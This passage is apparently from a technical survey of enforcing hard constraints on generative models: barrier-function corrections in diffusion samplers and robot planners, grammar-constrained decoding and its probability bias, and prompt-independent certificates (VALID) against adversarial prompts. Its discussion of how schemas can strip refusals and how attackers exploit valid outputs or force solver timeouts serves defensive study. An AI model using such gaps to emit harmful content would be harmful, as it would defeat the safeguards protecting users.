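The method leaves a step alone if it already meets the condition, and otherwise adds the smallest correction that makes it do so. Suppose the robot's centre is 1.5 metres from the pillar's centre, so h is 0.5, and the next step would bring it to 1.4 metres. With αΔt at 0.1, h has to stay at or above 0.45, so the correction moves the new position 5 centimetres outwards. In general, if h is linear and falls short by r, the smallest correction is

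r·∇h/‖∇h‖²

where ∇h is the gradient, which points in the direction in which h rises fastest. This is a projection onto the points that the condition allows at that step.

Guiding generation with the gradient of a barrier function, without enforcing the barrier condition, only penalises violations. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) tested a planner of this kind, CoBL-Diffusion, on a simulated robot arm among fixed obstacles. The planner reached the goal in every run but stayed within all the limits in only 5%. D-SafeMPC uses similar gradients but then passes each plan to an optimiser that imposes the limits as hard constraints. It reached the goal within all the limits in 80% of runs.

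An optimiser without the gradients succeeded in 90% of runs in the same scene, so the hard constraints seem to account for most of the improvement. With moving obstacles, the gradients helped by giving the optimiser a better starting point. D-SafeMPC succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs in three such scenes, compared with 43% to 75% for the optimiser without gradients. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and the planner had access to the obstacles' future positions.

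Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, also add barrier violations to a score that a search minimises, because gradients are not available for their systems. They derive a separate condition under which the resulting plan is safe.

### A tube that tightens around the output

Random noise almost never starts inside the feasible set, so at first there is no safety to preserve. Gadginmath and colleagues solve this by loosening the limit until it contains the noise and then tightening it during sampling. They replace h(x) with

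h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

The relaxation ε(t) starts at least as large as the initial violation, never increases during sampling, and ends at exactly 0. At each moment, the points where h̃ is at least 0 form a cross-section of a "constricting safety tube". If h(x) = 1 − x² and the noise starts at x = 2, the initial violation is 3. With a relaxation that shrinks linearly from 3, the tube extends to x = 2 at the start, 1.58 halfway through and 1 at the end.

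The sampler works as follows.

1. Draw the starting noise x and set ε large enough that h̃ is at least 0.
2. Draw the random noise for the next step.
3. Compute where the model's ordinary step would land with this noise.
4. Add the smallest correction for which the new value of h̃ is at least (1 − αΔt) times the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t reaches 0, and return x.

The proof is by induction. The choice of ε makes h̃ at least 0 at the start. If h̃ is at least 0 before a step, it is at least 0 afterwards, because step 4 keeps it above a non-negative multiple of its old value. At the end ε is 0, so h̃ equals h, and h(x) is at least 0.

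The feasible set doesn't have to be convex, and the proof assumes nothing about the model's learned direction f. A reward that pushes samples towards the infeasible region, or an attacker's prompt, can require larger corrections, but the conclusion still holds as long as the sampler finds them.

### Why the correction has to come after the noise

The order of steps 2 and 4 is essential. Suppose a controller had to choose its correction before the noise arrived. If it aimed for x = 0.7 with a limit of 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise would push x over the limit about once in 740 steps. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 13%. Aiming further below the limit reduces this chance, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the chance never reaches zero.

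Shorter steps do not solve the problem, because over a short time Δt, noise moves the state in proportion to √Δt, while a correction of bounded strength moves it in proportion to Δt, which is much smaller. A random path that touches the boundary therefore crosses it almost immediately unless the noise vanishes there. Gadginmath and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by So and colleagues, *Almost-sure safety guarantees of stochastic zero-control barrier functions do not hold*, for the result that controllers using only the state can't keep a noisy system inside its limits with certainty.

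Unlike a robot hit by a gust of wind, a sampler can avoid this limitation because its noise comes from a random number generator, so the program can read each value before acting.

Reading the noise first also has a cost. Gadginmath and colleagues give a bound on the KL divergence of the corrected output distribution from the model's own. If d is the correction at a given step, their bound is the average of

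Σ ‖d‖²/(2·g(t)²·Δt)

where the sum runs over all steps and g(t) is the noise level. The same correction contributes less to this sum when the noise is strong, so the formula favours correcting early.

However, the proof wrongly treats each corrected step as Gaussian noise with a shifted mean. This holds only if the correction does not depend on that step's noise. The bound fails in a one-step example where the starting point and the noise are both standard normal, f is 0, and the output must be at least 0. Half of the uncorrected outputs break this limit, so by the earlier inequality for KL budgets, any distribution with no violations has a KL divergence of at least ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) from the original, but the formula gives 0.5.

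The true divergence is infinite, because the corrections move half the outputs to exactly 0, a value with probability zero under the original model. The formula is valid for a controller that ignores the current noise, but such a controller can't guarantee the limit. Keeping corrections small is still sensible, but the formula does not prove that the outputs stay close to the original distribution.

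### What the program enforces

The program enforces only a linear approximation of the exact condition, replacing h with a straight line at the current point so that the formula above gives the smallest correction.

Suppose h(x) = 1 − x², αΔt = 1 and x = 0.9 near the end of sampling, when ε is practically 0. Then h(x) is 0.19 and its slope is −1.8. For a step of 0.105, the linear estimate of h is 0.19 − 0.189 = 0.001, so the step passes the test. But it lands at x = 1.005, where h is about −0.010 and the output violates the constraint.

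In this example the error equals the square of the step length, so doubling the step quadruples the error. A strong reward can increase the error by making steps as long as the linear test allows. It can also push the output sideways along a curved boundary, where the linear estimate of h doesn't change.

The shape of h determines whether the error is dangerous. The distance from the pillar's centre minus 1 metre is a convex function, so its linear estimate never exceeds its true value. The relaxation schedules that Gadginmath and colleagues propose are also convex, so a step that passes the linear test meets the exact condition too. For such limits, the theorem's guarantee applies whenever the program finds a correction. If h is concave, like 1 − x², the estimate can exceed the true value, and a step that passes the linear test may violate the exact condition. Gadginmath and colleagues don't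 bound the accumulated violation, which matters for the colour and smoothness limits in their experiments because those limits are concave.

The choice of α also affects how quickly a violation must be corrected. Their experiments use α = 0.5. If time runs from 1 to 0 in 100 steps, αΔt is 0.005, so a negative h̃ only has to move 0.5% closer to zero at each step. If an approximation error pushes the output out of the tube halfway through, the condition allows 78% of that violation to remain at the end.

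A small α can also make the condition impossible to meet at a safe point. Suppose h(x) = 1 − x², the relaxation starts at 3 and shrinks linearly, and after a tenth of the time the output is at x = 0, the safe point farthest from the boundary. Then h̃ is 3.7, and the condition requires at least 3.6815 after the next step. The relaxation shrinks by 0.03 in that step, so the highest possible value is 3.67. The program therefore has no solution, although Gadginmath and colleagues state that it always has one. Setting αΔt to 1 removes both problems because the next point then only has to lie inside the tube, but the output can then reach the edge of the tube more abruptly.

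The final check and safe default described earlier catch these errors. Before using the default, the program can repeat the correction. One more correction from 1.005 gives about 1.00001, which is still outside the limit, so the program should also aim for a point slightly inside it.

### Results with the tightening tube

Gadginmath and colleagues tested three kinds of output and found no constraint violations. One model generated trajectories of the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, over 1,000 time steps. The constraint limited the average squared mismatch with the equations to 0.001, and this limit had to be relaxed by about 16 to admit the starting noise. The corrected trajectory closely followed the true solution, whereas the uncorrected curves had the system's butterfly shape but did not solve its equations.

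Another test required part of a generated bedroom image to match a picture of a window. The window appeared correctly with both 50 and 200 sampling steps, although the rest of the room looked worse with 50. The researchers also tried a non-convex constraint that accepted either of two windows. The starting noise determined which window appeared, and that window met the tolerance each time.

In 100 episodes of a pushing task, the corrections also removed every smoothness violation by the robot policy described earlier. The mean reward stayed at 0.92, and each sample took about a third longer to generate.

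In a test that limits the colours in the lower third of an image, the published schedule ends at a small positive constant, but the theorem requires it to end at 0. With this schedule, the theorem would guarantee only that h stays above minus that constant. The images still met the original limit. They also looked more natural than an image made by projecting at every step, which had a black band across it, but this comparison rests on a few pictures.

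Gadginmath and colleagues expected most of the correction to happen early, when only the coarse layout is forming. To test this, they switched the corrections off before sampling ended. Omitting them for the last 5% of sampling made no visible difference to the window. Omitting them for the last 30% removed the thin bars across the glass, and omitting them for the last 60% also removed the view outside. Late corrections were therefore necessary for the details in this test, which used a single starting noise.

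They also compared four schedules for tightening the tube. The middle column of the table follows from the schedules' formulas. The right-hand column gives the largest difference at any step between the true value of h̃ and its linear estimate.

| Schedule | Relaxation left halfway | Largest linearisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 7.42 |
| Mild exponential | 32% | 10.04 |
| Strong exponential | 18% | 5.81 |
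| Cubic | 12.5% | 22.69 |

The tolerance on each pixel was 0.005, so even the smallest of these errors is more than a thousand times larger. Such an error can be harmless while the tube is wide, but near the end it would cause a violation.

Gadginmath and colleagues recommend the strong exponential schedule. They attribute its small error to early tightening and the cubic schedule's large error to late tightening. But according to their formulas, the cubic schedule tightens earliest. Each error also comes from a single starting noise, so the ranking is weak evidence for any schedule.

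The choice of schedule hardly affected the rest of the image. Outside the window, the FID between corrected and uncorrected images was about 47 for every schedule, and a measure of diversity was about 10% lower than without corrections. With only 500 images per set, some difference would appear even without corrections. The researchers did not report the FID between two sets of uncorrected images, so it is unclear how much of the 47 comes from the corrections.

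### Getting inside before a deadline

Other methods let a path start outside the true limit and force it inside before sampling ends. They need a condition that removes a violation completely in a finite time. If the violation shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, it gets ever smaller but never reaches zero. If V is the size of the violation, these methods can instead require it to shrink at a rate of at least κ·V^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The violation then disappears within a time of

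V₀^(1−ρ)/(κ·(1−ρ))

where V₀ is its initial size. With κ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, this time is the square root of V₀, so an initial violation of 1 disappears within 1 unit of time and one of 0.25 within half a unit. The designer has to choose κ large enough for the worst starting point. The formula describes continuous motion, so a program that takes finite steps needs a further argument.

*Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and Castro da Silva, 2026) compares three deadline-based methods. SafeDiffuser corrects a path during the denoising steps of a diffusion model. SafeFlow applies barrier functions to flow matching. SafeFlowMatcher lets the model predict a whole path without restrictions, then corrects it while gradually removing an initial allowance for violations. Gadginmath and colleagues criticise SafeDiffuser and SafeFlow for correction rules that grow without bound near the deadline, which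 can cause abrupt steering.

Zhang and colleagues tested all three on the same pretrained planner in each of three settings, adding obstacles that were not in its training data. The table gives the range of results across three obstacle layouts per setting.

| Method | Safe plans | Goal reached, point in a plane | Goal reached, robot arm | Goal reached, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0–38% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
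| SafeDiffuser | 100% | 0–34% | 0% | 0–7% |
| SafeFlow | 100% | 4–20% | 0–16% | 0–38% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 98–100% | 4–22% | 0–14% | 0–53% |
| Latent Barrier Steering | 100% | 82–100% | 98–100% | 90–95% |

The three earlier methods kept nearly every plan safe but rarely reached the goal. They move the points of a path the model has already chosen, which works well if the path only grazes an obstacle. If a new obstacle blocks the whole route, the corrections push the path to the obstacle's edge, where it may end. The researchers chose layouts that would require more than small repairs, so the table provides little evidence of how the methods perform on easier problems.

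Latent Barrier Steering uses a planner in which up to four numbers control the general course of a path, such as whether it passes above or below an obstacle. The method first changes the route by adjusting these numbers to increase the smallest safety margin along the path, then corrects the points that still break the limit. In the third layout, changing only the route gave safe plans in 10% to 20% of cases, and correcting only the points reached the goal in 0% to 53%.

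Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of best-of-n selection, choosing the path with the largest safety margin before correcting it. In the maze, this reached the goal in 48% of cases with four candidates and in none with 64. Choosing from more candidates favoured cautious paths that never completed the task, so a safety score can be over-optimised just as a reward can.

### Safe plans that robots execute unsafely

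All these guarantees apply to the generated plan, not the robot's actual motion. The robot must turn the plan into motor commands, and its feet may slip or its body may lag behind the planned positions. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee for the robot arm covers the planned path of its hand, but not tracking errors or collisions with the rest of the arm.

The difference can be very large. In *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026) tested planners on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on its torso height, and on a robot driving through a simulated warehouse. Every plan in the table below passed its barrier test. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which the robot still broke the limit.

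| Planner | Hopper | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | 85% | 19% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 99% | 11% |
| SafeStreamingFlow, with measured positions | 0% | 1% |

SafeStreamingFlow is the researchers' own method, but three of the four also developed SafeFlowMatcher, so they had little reason to make SafeFlowMatcher look bad. SafeStreamingFlow's only violation in the warehouse happened after the planned motion had ended.

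A plan can also pass a barrier test but be impossible to follow, for example if corrections put neighbouring waypoints on opposite sides of a pillar. On two simulated racing tracks, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher met the barrier condition in every plan but never reached the goal. Some of their plans consisted of points scattered across the map.

SafeStreamingFlow avoids the mismatch between denoising steps and the robot's motion by generating one moment of motion at a time.

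1. Predict the robot's next position and speed from its current state, the start and the goal.
2. Compute the motor command that would follow this prediction.
3. Change the command as little as possible so that it meets the barrier condition.
4. Execute the command, measure the robot's new state and repeat.

The barrier condition in step 3 has to include speed. Suppose a robot has 10 centimetres of clearance and approaches an obstacle at 2 metres per second, with a new command every tenth of a second. In the planner's simple motion model, a command changes the speed first and the position one step later, so the robot will be 10 centimetres past the limit at the next step whatever the next command is. A high-order barrier function prevents this by also limiting how fast the clearance may shrink, so the robot has to slow down while it still has room.

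This approach needs far less computation than correcting every point of a path at every denoising step. Correcting every point would mean solving about 131,000 small optimisation problems for a warehouse plan with 512 points and 256 denoising steps. Jang and colleagues measured 6.9 seconds of optimisation per plan for SafeDiffuser and less than 0.1 seconds for SafeStreamingFlow.

Measuring the robot's state during the motion also matters. On one of the racing tracks, SafeStreamingFlow ran without these measurements and planned the whole drive from its own predictions. All 100 plans met the barrier condition, but the car broke the limit in 20 of the runs.

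Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, found that the planner with the safest plans is not always the safest in execution. They applied the barrier condition to successive positions in a plan, and a second neural network computed the command that would lead from one position to the next. They compared projection with the augmented Lagrangian method, which leaves small violations in the plan. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the plans from projection had no violations, but the violation rate in execution was 0.81%, compared with 0.03% for the augmented Lagrangian method. Projection was also about 300 times slower per denoising step. The results come from ten random environments, and the setup assumes no limits on the commands.

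Real motors do have limits, which can leave a robot without any safe command. Jang and colleagues have not proved that step 3 always has a solution. All their tests were in simulation, and in the largest maze step 3 sometimes had no solution and the robot violated the constraint in a few runs. The filter of Römer and colleagues, described earlier, handles this case by always keeping a verified braking manoeuvre ready.

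## Enforcing exact rules on text, code and graphs

Barrier functions rely on a margin that shrinks gradually, but many rules on text have no such margin. For example, a single missing bracket can stop a program from compiling. However, a language model picks each token from a finite list, so the sampler can test every option before choosing one. Constrained decoding removes the options that would break the rule, without retraining or linear approximation.

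### Masking tokens that lead nowhere

Suppose a model must answer in JSON, a text format for exchanging data, using the form {"x": 17} with any integer in place of 17. A finite automaton can track this format. It has a fixed number of states, such as "expects a digit" and "complete", and each new token determines its next state.

1. Compute the network's probability for every token in the vocabulary.
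2. Set the probability to zero for every token after which no valid completion exists. Engineers call this masking.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum and draw a token.
4. Move the automaton to its next state and go back to step 1. Stop when the draw is the end marker, which the mask permits only in a "complete" state.

A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so many systems use a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building large expressions out of smaller ones. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an incremental parser reads the text so far and returns the permitted next tokens. The method needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which commercial services did not expose at the time. Providers now apply the masks that block forbidden tokens themselves. Dang, Song and colleagues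 give the OpenAI API as an example in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026).

By induction, the text has a valid completion after every step. The sampler stops only when the text itself is valid, so every finished output obeys the rule. This guarantee doesn't depend on the prompt, the weights or the reward. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning, so the optimiser can only shift probability among valid outputs. The mask gives invalid outputs a probability of exactly zero, which training can't do, as explained earlier.

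### Where the guarantee fails in practice

The proof covers only finished outputs, but most systems cut an answer off at a maximum length. Dang and colleagues describe a model that keeps opening braces. A valid completion still exists after each brace, but the model reaches the limit before it has closed them all. In their test on JSON function calls with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking satisfied the schema (the formal description of the required format) about 95% of the time, even with 16 candidates per answer.

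Their stricter mask also counts the remaining tokens. The program works backwards from the "complete" states and records which states can still finish in the space left. With plain nested brackets, for example, if four brackets are open and five tokens remain, the mask bans another opening bracket because it would leave five brackets to close and only four tokens. With this mask, every output satisfied the schema. Generation took 10% longer than with no mask, compared with 8% for ordinary masking.

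The stricter mask requires a finite automaton, which can be large. For SQL, a database query language, the automaton had about 32,000 states in a compact form that allows several next states per token. The standard form, with one next state per token, did not fit in memory.

Another difficulty is that a model's tokens rarely match the grammar's symbols. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the grammar contains the operators bvand, bvor and bvlshr, and the model writes "b" and "v" as separate tokens. At that point the parser has not received a whole symbol, so a separate component, the lexer, has to track which operators are still possible. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles the mismatch by analysing the model's vocabulary and the grammar's symbols together in advance.

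Like any check, the mask must be sound, meaning it may ban some valid tokens but must never permit an invalid one. If it bans every token, the system must fall back on its safe default.

Some rules are also hard to check on unfinished text. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) used a JSON checker that could detect only some schema violations before the document was complete. Applying the checker token by token raised the share of valid documents from 68.3% to 78.1%, which is far short of a guarantee.

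*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six widely used frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Gemini, on about 10,000 real schemas and found that they did not cover every type of constraint. If a framework ignores a feature, such as a requirement that all items in a list differ, its mask enforces a looser rule than the schema. Running a complete validator on the finished document catches both this failure and truncated answers.

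### Valid outputs with the wrong probabilities

Masking can distort the relative probabilities of valid answers even when it works perfectly. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are. The mask permits both openings because each can lead to a valid answer, so 90% of the outputs still start with A.

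Discarding invalid answers and drawing again would give a very different result. Out of 1,000 unrestricted answers, 9 are valid and start with A, and 100 are valid and start with B. Answers starting with A therefore make up 9/109, or about 8%, of the model's distribution conditioned on validity.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect with the language model Mixtral. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a constraint. They then applied a grammar that accepted only 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. Whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to complete the string as 00000, although the model gave that string a tiny probability.

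The general formula is short. Let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. Masking multiplies the probability of a valid output by

1/(Z₁·Z₂·…·Z_n)

This factor differs between outputs, and *AdapTrack* (2025) derives how it changes the ratio between the probabilities of two valid outputs. Conditioning on validity preserves these ratios because it multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor.

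*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the masked model's KL divergence from the original is the average of the sum of ln(1/Z_t). If the mask excludes all invalid continuations after A in a single step, the divergence in the illustration is 0.9·ln 100, or about 4.1 nats. Conditioning on validity gives a divergence of 2.2 nats, the minimum for any model that produces only valid outputs.

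The difference matters for harms that the grammar does not rule out. Suppose 0.1% of the model's unrestricted answers are valid but harmful, and all of these start with A. Conditioning raises the harmful share to about 0.9%, while masking raises it to 10%. A harm rate measured without the mask can therefore be far lower than the rate with it.

### Correcting the probabilities

To sample correctly, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued freely after that token. In the illustration, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Normalising the weights 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1 gives A its 8%. Masking in effect treats every positive c as 1. Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for a large network.

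Drawing complete outputs until one is valid avoids the problem, but takes about nine draws on average in the illustration. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of draws by recording invalid beginnings and excluding them from later attempts, without changing the probabilities of valid outputs.

ASAp, the algorithm of Park and colleagues, draws every answer under the mask. It first estimates c as 1 for every permitted beginning, then lowers the estimates as it finds from the samples how much probability leads to dead ends. The estimates converge to the true values, but on some problems they had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

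*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) starts from a valid output and repeatedly proposes a changed version, also generated under the mask. A standard acceptance rule makes the results approach the right distribution. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid output.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) writes several answers in parallel. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use three operations:

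1. Extend each unfinished answer with a token drawn under the mask.
2. Multiply the answer's weight by Z_t.
3. Draw a new set of answers from the current one in proportion to their weights, then make the weights equal.

With ten answers in the illustration, typically nine start with A and one with B. After the mask excludes the invalid continuations, each A answer has a weight of 0.01 and the B answer a weight of 1. The share of A is then 0.09/1.09, which is the correct 8%. But in 35% of runs no answer starts with B, so SMC has no B answer to copy. With 50 answers, this happens in 0.5% of runs. Using a small number of answers distorts the probabilities but can't produce an invalid token.

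Checking every token is slow if the rule is an arbitrary program, because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. The sampler of Lipkin and colleagues draws one token and checks only that token. If it fails, the sampler excludes it and draws again. The sampler typically checked two or three tokens per step, and in a pattern-matching test it cut the time per example from 6.9 seconds to 0.13 seconds. A few extra draws give the unbiased estimate of Z_t that SMC needs.

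The table shows their accuracy and time per example on three tasks. For JSON, accuracy means that the document conforms to the schema. In goal inference, the model translates a description of an agent's goal into a formal language.

| Method | JSON | Text-to-SQL | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68.3%, 2.4 s | 53.0%, 0.8 s | 3.2%, 1.1 s |
| One answer, constrained token by token | 78.1%, 3.8 s | 56.9%, 1.1 s | 18.0%, 0.8 s |
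| Ten complete answers, invalid ones discarded | 84.5%, 6.2 s | 60.0%, 2.8 s | 20.5%, 4.6 s |
| SMC with five answers | 90.3%, 10.5 s | 60.8%, 5.3 s | 52.8%, 2.6 s |

SMC helped greatly with goal inference. For SQL, its lead over discarding invalid answers was within the margin of error, and SMC took about twice as long.

Loula and colleagues also found only modest benefits from correcting the probabilities. In their SQL test, masking raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%, and the correction raised it further to 59.7%. On several other tasks, they gained much more by adding checks that are too slow to run on every token, such as executing the code or simulating a plan.

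Dang and colleagues estimate c with a simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model. With four candidates per answer, their method reached 67.9% accuracy on SQL, compared with 65.4% for ordinary masking. But in speed tests, it took 3 to 10 times as long per token as generation without constraints.

Özgü and colleagues use a faster method called SHIM. They collect 1,000 unrestricted answers per grammar and train a small model to predict c from the candidate token and the states of the parser and lexer. On average, SHIM's KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times lower than masking's and about ten times lower than ASAp's. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, and ASAp took up to 20 times as long. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask permits, so a wrong prediction can make an answer worse but not invalid.

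More faithful sampling does not always produce better answers. In tests by Park and colleagues, ASAp solved binary arithmetic problems 38% more often than masking did, but it solved text string problems 73% less often and converged more slowly on them.

### Type rules for program code

A program can be grammatical and still fail to compile, for example because it uses text where a number belongs. A mask can also enforce type rules, but this requires looking further ahead. If a line of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, begins with "let n: number =", the mask must permit a quotation mark next, because the line could continue with "abc".length, which is a number. The decoder therefore has to check whether any sequence of operations could still lead to the required type.

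*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reports that type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75.3% and 52.1% on two standard sets of programming problems. When repairing broken code, models resolved 53.7% more errors with the constraints than with ordinary decoding. The share of programs that worked correctly also rose, but a program that compiles can still produce wrong results.

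The benefit of enforcing a rule depends on the model and on how well the rule fits the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints that match the target code help a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion. The larger model presumably makes fewer mistakes that a mask could prevent.

### Text that a model fills in out of order

Some diffusion models for text fill in several blanks at a time, in any order, so a parser cannot simply process the text from left to right. The network also predicts each blank separately. If two blanks need a matching pair of brackets, either round or square, and the network gives both types equal probability in each position, independent draws will match only half the time.

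*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) solves this by sampling the automaton's states together with the tokens, and proves that each draw exactly follows the network's prediction conditioned on the rule. But exact steps can still add up to a biased result, according to *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026). The network's predictions change as the blanks fill up, so the corrections made at different steps don't combine into the right overall distribution. The remedy is again SMC, which uses the exact step to extend each answer.

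*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) instead projects the token probabilities at each step, much like the projection methods described earlier, so it can limit a score for the whole text. It reports no violations of its toxicity thresholds and full compliance in its instruction-following tests, but these results don't prove that the constraints will always hold. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) puts the method's computational overhead at 5 to 20 times.

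### Graphs and logic solvers

A graph consists of points joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Some rules on graphs, such as having no cycles, still hold after edges are removed. *Generative Modelling of Structurally Constrained Graphs* (2024) uses this property. Its noising process deletes edges, its generator adds them back, and a projector ensures that every intermediate graph follows the rule.

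The same approach fails for a rule that all points must be connected, because deleting an edge can disconnect them. PRODIGY, another projection method, is efficient only when the projection has a simple formula (*Graph Guided Diffusion*, 2025), and other rules need slower solvers.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can handle many of these rules. They take a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, and look for values that make it true. *Hard-Constrained Graph Generation with Discrete-Projection Diffusion* uses an SMT solver to make a diffusion model's graphs comply. To save time, it also trains a neural network to imitate the solver. The network does not guarantee compliance as the solver does, and the reported validity rates range from 99% to 100%. A final check would take little computation, because checking a finished graph is usually much easier than finding one.

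In *Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees* (2026), a network proposes molecular fragments and an SMT solver assembles them. The solver must obey the chemical and structural rules but treats the network's preferred connections as optional. It can return a solution, a proof that none exists, or "unknown", often because it ran out of time. The system should use the safe default in the last two cases. Attackers who can choose the rules may be able to force timeouts.

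*GenCO* (2024) runs a solver during training, so the network learns from feasible designs, such as playable game levels, instead of uncorrected drafts.

### Harmful outputs that obey the rule

A correct mask blocks every invalid output, but an attacker or optimiser can still choose any valid one. If a schema includes a free-text field, that field can hold the health chatbot's plan for tax fraud and the output is still valid JSON. Even without an attacker, the content can be wrong. In tests by Dang and colleagues, every function call made with the stricter mask satisfied its schema, but in JSON format at most about 72% called the right function with the right arguments. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the values in an answer as well as its compliance with the schema.

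A mask can remove a safe answer. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, but the schema has no place for a refusal. Masking and exact conditioning both give refusals a probability of zero, so every output comes from the 1% of cases in which the model would have complied. A schema for a public service should therefore include a way to refuse, and the threat model should state who can write or change the schema.

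Designers can write rules that restrict some of what an output does, as well as its format. If a grammar for database queries has no command for deleting data, no query can delete any. If the grammar also lists the permitted tables and omits the payroll table, no query can read it. A payment schema can cap each payment at 500 dollars and restrict the recipients to an approved list. An optimiser could still send 500 dollars to an approved recipient ten times, because the rule applies to each payment separately. Capping the total would require a checker that keeps a record of earlier payments.

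Machine-checked proofs can cover much more of a program's behaviour, but only what the specification states. No practical grammar for free text separates every plan for tax fraud from every legitimate answer about tax, so restricting topics requires a different kind of guarantee.

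## Bounding forbidden outputs for every possible prompt

No parser can recognise every answer about tax fraud, but a service can limit the probability of giving one. Domain certification, introduced by Emde and colleagues, limits this probability for every prompt an attacker could write. The designer first sorts all possible answers into a permitted domain, a forbidden set, and off-topic text that needs no blocking, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times. Off-topic text belongs in the forbidden set if an attacker would want it or it could do harm. A health service may also forbid harmless text, such as love poems, to avoid paying to generate it.

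An atomic certificate is an upper bound on the probability of one particular answer. A domain certificate is a single bound that covers each answer in the forbidden set.

### Scoring the answer without the prompt

The VALID algorithm uses two language models. A capable model L generates the answers. A much smaller guide model G, trained only on permitted material, assigns a probability G(y) to each finished answer y without receiving the prompt.

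1. Draw an answer y from L, given the prompt x.
2. If L(y|x)/G(y) is at most 2^(kN), return y and stop. N is the number of tokens in y, and k is a threshold that the designer sets.
3. After T rejected answers, return "Abstained".

In any one round, the system returns y with probability L(y|x) if y passes the test, and with probability 0 if it fails. Passing means that L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so this is an upper bound in both cases. Adding up at most T rounds gives

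M(y|x) ≤ T·2^(kN)·G(y)

where M is the complete system. The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can use the prompt to make L more likely to write y, but once L(y|x) exceeds the threshold, the test rejects y every time.

Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the answer "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that orders the model to repeat the sentence makes L very likely to write it, which raises the ratio and can cause a rejection. An attacker can therefore get the sentence accepted only with prompts that make L unlikely to write it.

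The proof assumes that L(y|x) is the actual probability that the program draws y. If a service adjusts the probabilities during sampling, for example by lowering the temperature to favour likely tokens, it also has to use the adjusted probabilities in the test.

The threshold depends on the length of the answer because the ratio tends to grow with every token. In another of the paper's examples, L gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of 2 per token for the on-topic answer and 10 for the off-topic one. With k = 2, the test allows a factor of 4 per token, so it accepts the on-topic answer and rejects the off-topic one at any length. A fixed threshold of 1,000 would reject on-topic answers of ten or more tokens. For an off-topic answer of 20 tokens,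 the length-dependent test gives a bound for one round of (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

A designer could serve answers directly from a small specialised model, but the answers would be worse. In a toy sorting task, a model trained only on the permitted task produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a larger general model.

### Tests in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, L was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. They trained the guide on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and then on Llama's answers to such questions. The off-topic answers came from a general reading-comprehension dataset.

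With k set so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic answers in each of the three domains had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median medical test answer, the bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability Llama assigned to it under an ordinary prompt.

The results varied more for off-topic answers that Llama generated itself. The median bound was 33 orders of magnitude below the ordinary probability, but for a tenth of the answers the bound was at least 8 orders of magnitude above it. For those answers, the certificate helps only against prompts that would otherwise raise the probability above the bound.

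Tighter bounds make the system reject more correct answers. In the PubMedQA test, a question counted as correct if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the dataset's own long answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Since VALID judged reference answers, the scores don't measure the accuracy of the system's own long answers.

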